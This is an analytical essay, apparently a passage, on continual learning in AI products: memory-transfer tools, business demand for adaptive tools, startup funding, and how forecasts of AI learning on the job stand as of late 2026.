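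Not everyone wants a chatbot with persistent memory, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted when OpenAI made ChatGPT draw more on past chats, files and email in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual plans, but people on business plans have to turn it on themselves. Claude also doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion by default. Because of these defaults, the number of people with memory switched on would be a poor measure of how many want it.

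No public figures appear to show whether memory makes customers stay longer. Comparing renewal rates between people with long and short memory files would be misleading. People who use a chatbot every day build up more memories and are also more likely to renew, which could explain the whole difference. A company could find out by giving memory to a random half of its new users and comparing cancellations after six months. Cursor ran a randomized test of its retrained model, but reported accepted edits and complaints, not renewals. Perhaps the closest evidence is the Microsoft customers who kept their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, though they may have done so partly to avoid testing a replacement.

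The companies behave as if memory stops people from switching. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for bringing memories over from a rival. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old chatbot, which summarizes what it knows about them. The user then pastes that summary into the new chatbot. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who have "spent months teaching another AI" how they work. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026), a product manager at Google, writes that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Neither company says how many people have used its tool, or how many of them would have switched anyway.

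If a customer's memories improve a chatbot's work by 10 points, a rival without them has to be more than 10 points better to be worth switching to. If an import tool preserves 60% of that benefit, about the share that survived when two models swapped rules in the banking experiment, the rival has to be only a little more than 4 points better. Easy transfers therefore make it harder for a company to keep customers with memory alone, and increase the reward for having the better model.

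The tools don't cover everyone. Google's accepts both summaries and full chat histories, in files of up to 5 gigabytes according to Google, but it can't import project files. At launch, it wasn't available to business accounts or to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Companies probably have the most local knowledge to lose, so excluding business accounts left out many of the customers for whom switching is hardest. Anthropic's tool works on business plans too, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to move memories into and out of Claude.

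If memories were hard to move, adaptive products would keep their customers longer, but this wouldn't necessarily show that customers preferred them. Someone might stay with a mediocre chatbot only because teaching another would take weeks. The advantage would then go to the company that reached the customer first, which might not be the one whose agent learned best.

### What business customers told researchers

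*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence of what companies want. It reports that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. According to the report, the main obstacle was that most tools don't retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects between January and June 2025. They worked with NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that builds infrastructure for AI agents.

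One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized tool for analyzing contracts, but she preferred ChatGPT for drafting. She still wouldn't use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it didn't retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. Among executives, 66% wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63% wanted ones that retain context.

Most of the criticism was of the 95% figure. According to Challapally and colleagues, 60% of organizations had investigated specialized AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. If these are all percentages of the same group, 25% of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded and 75% failed. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that the report doesn't make clear what each percentage is a share of. He also quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor,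 who couldn't find the basis for the 95% figure. Werbach pointed out that a tool counted as successful only if it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so an "unsuccessful" one might still have brought some return.

In the Marketing AI Institute's *That Viral MIT Study Claiming 95% of AI Pilots Fail?*, founder Paul Roetzer criticized the MIT study for relying on 52 interviews and on returns measured six months after a pilot. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasted the study's result with an October 2025 Wharton report in which 75% of enterprises already saw positive returns. Raynovich's database of more than 130 corporate projects also shows many gains, although he admits that it favors successes.

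For the question of adaptation, the supposed cause of failure matters more than the rate, but the evidence for that cause is mixed. When the researchers asked people to rate common obstacles to expanding AI, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about output quality. The other obstacles on the chart were poor user experience, lack of executive support and difficulty managing change. None of these five is a lack of learning, although a tool that forgets could contribute to several. A complaint that AI "doesn't learn from our feedback" appears in a separate chart about what keeps chatbots out of important work.

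Fortune (2025) took the report's phrase "learning gap" to mean that people and companies hadn't learned how to use AI. This reading fits the obstacles Challapally and colleagues list at least as well as their own explanation does, though it isn't mainly what they meant.

Executives who described how they chose a supplier also gave learning modest weight. A trusted vendor came first among their six priorities, and the ability to improve over time came fifth, below clear boundaries on the use of data. One head of procurement preferred to wait for an existing supplier to add AI, because people there already understood the company's policies.

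Companies' adoption decisions are even weaker evidence that customers reward adaptation. About 40% had successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots, compared with 5% for specialized tools, even though users complained that the chatbots didn't retain information. Users who preferred the chatbots cited better answers, a familiar interface and greater trust. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because specialized tools were held to a stricter definition of success, but they suggest that a good product that doesn't retain information could beat a poor one that a company had paid to customize.

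Challapally and colleagues also found that customized tools from outside suppliers that could learn reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. They acknowledge that companies that buy tools may differ from those that build them. The two groups of tools also differ in who made them as well as in whether they learn, so the comparison can't isolate the value of learning.

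The strongest statement in favor of selection comes from the chief information officer of a financial company, which was comparing five AI products and planned to buy whichever best learned its processes. The officer expected switching to be prohibitively expensive afterward. Such a choice would favor adaptive products, but this is one anonymous buyer describing a decision the company hadn't yet made. Challapally and colleagues predicted that several large companies would make similar commitments within about 18 months, and recommended NANDA's own technology among the ways to prepare. They completed their research before Claude had memory, so their interviews can't show how customers responded to most of the changes since then.

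### What investors are betting on

Investors can fund AI that keeps learning before customers adopt it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves systems that improve through use. The count includes systems that improve through memory or rewritten instructions, as well as those that update their weights. The best-funded companies have very different plans.

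Adaption Labs intends to leave a model's core weights unchanged. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) describes one of its methods, which keeps a set of small trained adapters and chooses among them for each question. Hooker, a co-founder, wants to eliminate the long written instructions that companies now give models, which she says often stop working when a new model version comes out. If she is right, notes are harder to transfer to a new model than the open standard for skills suggests.

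Engram, by contrast, trains a team's knowledge into added weights. Its founders told Sequoia Capital that they were working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Co-founder Dan Biderman said a trained model could answer some questions with 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000. But Engram needs access to a model's weights, so open models are the easiest for it to use. A customer may therefore have to give up a more capable closed model to get one trained on its team's knowledge.

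The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* describes agents that would learn each workplace's rules and relationships as they worked there. In *Noeri Raises $110 Million in Funding Led by Menlo Ventures*, Chaturvedi (2026) reports that Noeri is developing self-improving systems for businesses and scientific research. Yejin Choi, who gave the warning at Davos about safety tests, is one of Noeri's founders.

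Other companies have broader aims. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) says the company, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that Tworek's company is developing new learning algorithms and plans to automate its own research first. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* covers the launch of Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company.

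The table also includes figures from Wheatley's *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (2026), CTech's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*, and Axios.

| Company | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Cooley |
| Noeri | $110 million, November 2026 | Wheatley |
| Engram | $98 million, 2026 | CTech |
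| Adaption Labs | $50 million, February 2026 | Kahn |
| NeoCognition | $40 million, 2026 | The Next Web |
| Core Automation | Seeking up to $500 million, August 2026 | Axios |
| Oak Lab | Amount unclear | – |

The completed rounds add up to about $1.4 billion, but Ineffable accounts for nearly four fifths of that. Kahn says only that Ineffable's approach could, in some configurations, lead to models that learn continuously. Much of the money therefore backs a new way to create intelligence, and it isn't clear that the resulting models would keep learning after deployment. Without Ineffable, the total is just under $300 million, spread across companies that disagree about what should change in a deployed system.

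These sums reflect what investors believe, sometimes only about the founders. NeoCognition had about 15 employees and no publicly available product when it announced its funding. Engram had 13 employees and a valuation of $600 million. Investors can also make money even if few customers choose the product, for example if a larger company buys the startup for its researchers.

Investors may also be hoping for customers who can't easily leave. Kleiner Perkins, which invested in Engram, writes that an organization's memory becomes more proprietary the more the organization uses Engram's product. A company that had trained a model on years of its work would have to pay to train another model on its own records to move that knowledge to a rival, if the contract allowed that. Pasting a summary into the rival's chatbot wouldn't transfer what the first model had learned.

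## How soon deployed systems were expected to adapt

Investors in these startups are betting that agents that learn will be good enough to sell before the money runs out. Several researchers and commentators have predicted when such agents will be ready. Most of the dates they gave are years away, but a few fall at the end of 2026, so people could start checking those predictions by early December.

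### The predictions

Patel made the most clearly testable forecast. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented on the essay that he gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. Two months earlier, he and his co-authors had released AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027.

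Transformer quotes three other people in the table: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Sholto Douglas, a researcher there; and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast released in October 2025.

| Who | When | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Apr 2025 | The leading developer updates its best model's weights daily | Early 2027 | Not due |
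| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 (50% chance) | Not due, not yet met |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same ability | End of 2028 (50% chance) | Not due, not yet met |
| Amodei | July or Aug 2025 | Continual learning is easier than it seems | None | Impossible to score |
| Lambert | Aug 2025 | Chatbot memory starts to seem magical | Early 2027 | Not due, no agreed test |
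| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | Closing this and other gaps takes about a decade | About 2035 | Not due |
| Douglas | Dec 2025 | Continual learning is solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| Patel | Dec 2025 | Developers release a partial version | End of 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| Patel | Dec 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 more years | Not due |
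| Mowshowitz | Feb 2026 | Skills and context are plainly good enough | End of 2026 | Disputed |

Patel and Kokotajlo gave dates four years apart for learning on the job, but their forecasts for 2028 were similar. Patel gave even odds that by then an AI could do his business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. Kokotajlo thought this was roughly as hard as superhuman programming, which he expected in early 2028. Patel expected learning on the job to take another four years, while Kokotajlo expected it later the same year because superhuman AI programmers would speed up AI research so much.

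In a Dwarkesh Podcast comment, Kokotajlo described the intermediate steps in AI 2027. In the scenario, the developer fine-tunes its model on new data every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. This produces a crude form of continual learning in early 2027 and a better one by the middle of the year. All of this learning is pooled, so the scenario could come true without any customer having a separate set of weights.

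Karpathy's estimate of a decade is hard to compare with these dates because it also covers other gaps, such as using a computer reliably. He has said elsewhere that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, which could take two years or ten years.

### What safety researchers expected

In 2026, Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers about continual learning and reported answers from nine of them, not all of whom answered every question. Five of seven thought there was a less than 50% chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years, and three of those five put the chance below 30%. But four of six thought the first transformative AI was more likely than not to be a continual learner, and three of those four put the chance above 70%. Transformative AI here means AI that can do the work of most full-time jobs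 in the world, or work that earns more than half of the world's wages.

The two sets of answers are compatible, because someone who expects transformative AI in ten years can be confident that it will learn continually and still doubt that systems that do so will be common in three years.

The word "widespread" also affected respondents' answers. One respondent gave 40% but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that were too expensive, unreliable or insecure for general use. Another expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years. In two comments, respondents read the survey's definition as requiring changes to weights, which would exclude an agent that writes its own skill files. Another respondent suspected that continual learning was much closer than the survey implied, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

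The respondents weren't all forecasting the same thing, which may partly explain why answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. The sample was also tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random from safety researchers, a result of five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They weren't chosen at random, and Subramani and colleagues call the survey fairly low-effort, so it is better evidence that informed people disagree than of what most of them believe.

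The UK AI Security Institute instead uses eight indicators to assess progress against limitations that AI may have to overcome to reach AGI. One of them is continual learning after deployment. Repeated assessments could eventually show how fast this ability is improving, which a single survey can't. But they wouldn't measure demand, so the institute could record a large advance that few customers wanted to pay for.

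### Which forecasts have come true?

Three of the forecasts have a deadline of the end of 2026. Whether they were right depends on what counts as continual learning. A broad definition includes any lasting improvement in how well a deployed system does its work, even if it comes from notes, while a narrow one requires each deployment's weights to change from its own experience.

| Forecast for 2026 | Lasting improvement by any means | Weight updates for each deployment |
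|---|---|---|
| Douglas: solved in a satisfying way | Partly right | Wrong so far |
| Mowshowitz: skills and context plainly good enough | Right for some jobs, but not plainly | Not what he predicted |
| Patel: a partial version on sale | Largely right | Wrong so far |

On the broad definition, the ability clearly exists. The leading chatbots have memory, and in experiments agents have improved at new tasks in a familiar environment by keeping records of earlier ones. The claim that continual learning is "solved" is harder to defend, because in the *Continual Learning Exam* the best agent completed all five assignments in under a quarter of the job sequences. Douglas did not say what would count as satisfying, so two judges could disagree about whether he was right even if they had the same evidence.

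Mowshowitz predicted that notes would be good enough and that this would be clear within the year. He has a good case for the first prediction in work that depends on local facts, such as answering a company's phones. The second looks wrong, because well-informed people still disagree. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still doubted that an AI carrying only text files between sessions could do whole jobs as well as a person. Chan's talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, also discussed what would happen *after* researchers solve continual learning.

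Under the narrow definition, there is little evidence of success to weigh against the failures. No leading developer is publicly known to update weights separately for each customer from everyday use. This counts against Douglas's prediction but not against that of Mowshowitz, who expected developers to manage without such updates.

Patel predicted that in 2026 developers would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. Improved memory features fit the prediction about progress better than the one about the name, since companies mostly market them as memory. Cursor's five-hour loop is a better example, though it pooled data across users. Patel doesn't seem to have thought the problem was nearly solved. In June, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* criticized AI companies for throwing away their most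 valuable data.

The daily updates in AI 2027 need to be judged by a third standard, because they change the model's weights but not separately for each deployment. Cursor was updating a model more than once a day in March 2026, almost a year before the scenario's date. But the scenario is about a leading developer's best model, and Cursor was training a coding model built on another developer's model. A leading developer could also be making daily updates internally without disclosing them.

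The two definitions can give opposite answers even for Patel's own podcast. According to an advertisement on the page for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, his team uses an agent called Grok Bot as a producer. The agent reads the transcript of each rough cut, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and sends him the best candidates for clips. Picking clips was one of the jobs he had complained about in 2025. An agent with a lasting file of his preferences can meet the broad definition if the file improves with use. The advertisement is a paid endorsement, and it mentions that he still has human editors. In November, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but couldn't be his video editor. So by his own test,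 the ability he had forecast for 2032 hadn't arrived.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in the second half of 2026, mostly because AI had started to speed up AI research.

Patel changed his mind the most. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Those fields presumably include video editing, so the new forecast implies that 2032 was too late.

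He had also reversed his earlier view that automated researchers were unlikely to solve continual learning. He now thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because researchers can measure whether a change improved a model and keep trying. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate makes it more plausible that AI will find a way to learn on the job, but leading some of today's research doesn't show that AI can find a new learning algorithm.

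In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates slightly further.

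The larger change came in November, after METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had argued in 2025 that learning on the job would come soon after automated research. If he still thinks so, he probably now expects such learning around the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2028.

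AI 2027 has had a mixed record. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75%. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027, when its daily updates begin. At 75% of the pace, those 21 months would take 28, so the updates would begin around August 2027. But the November estimate put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of the scenario, so a developer could make up some of the lost time.

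Others were more skeptical. In October, Lambert (2026) predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models would become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expected this to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outperform every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

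Three researchers who spoke to Patel in September expected learning to come from faster updates. They were Beren Millidge, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the conversation, 张 reports that they expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, and finally an hour. They thought developers would really have solved continual learning at that point.

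The average interval between Claude Opus models fell by about a third in roughly a year, to 57 days. Judging by release dates alone, it would take about ten more years at that rate to reach one day. Developers might reach daily updates sooner by making many small updates instead of full releases, as Cursor did. O'Neill warned that some common training methods cause catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred small updates, and that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers have to start again. He also named a failure to solve continual learning as one reason superintelligence might not have arrived by 2036, although he thought this unlikely.

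Even if developers solve the technical problem, some customers may get models that keep learning later than others. In August, Patel estimated that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 outputs at once. A large company with its own set of weights might run enough agents to reach that level, but a single user with their own weights could need over 100 times as much computation per output as one who shares a model. Unless adapters can hold enough of what an agent learns, big organizations might have agents with their own weights years before small businesses do.

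Patel also expected competition to intensify once models learned mainly from deployment. Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned from customers, a delay like that would give a rival's model four months of experience that Anthropic's lacked. He thought learning would then give the leading companies a lasting advantage, because a customer who switched would lose an agent with months of experience. He had predicted in December 2025 that rivals would quickly copy the learning method, but the advantage could last even if they did, since copying the method doesn't transfer what a customer's agent has learned.

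### Do forecasters underestimate this too?

All these dates may be too late if people generally underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

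Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

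Under Todd's rule for company leaders, something they predict within 12 months takes one to three times that long. Applying the rule to Douglas's forecast would put the arrival of continual learning between December 2026 and December 2028. This range is only suggestive, because Douglas is a researcher rather than a company leader and the rule summarizes forecasts about other things. Still, a missed one-year deadline would be weak evidence against arrival by 2028.

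Todd's finding may not carry over to continual learning. Part of his own error came from doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Continual learning has no comparable trend yet, because the main benchmarks that measure learning across a series of work tasks only appeared in 2026.

Forecasters were also least accurate about tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers can give a model millions of mathematics problems and reward correct solutions, but they have no such check for whether a video editor has understood an audience. Forecasts about AI's role in the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP. Patel observed in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive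 as fast as optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predicted.

Revenue is an exception, and it complicates Patel's argument. He had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, ahead of the $90 billion that superforecasters expected by the end of that year. Revenue grew this quickly while the weights of most deployed models stayed fixed, so developers may have felt less pressure to update them than Patel's reasoning implied.

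A developer can also build a system that keeps learning and not sell it. An AI can solve a mathematics problem without a customer's consent, but to sell an agent that updates its weights from a company's work, the developer has to satisfy the company's lawyers, make sure the agent passes safety tests after each update, and justify the cost of running separate weights. Automated research might speed up the search for a method much more than it speeds up those steps. Checking the result also takes time, because finding out whether an agent has learned as much as a human editor would in six months requires letting it work for six months.
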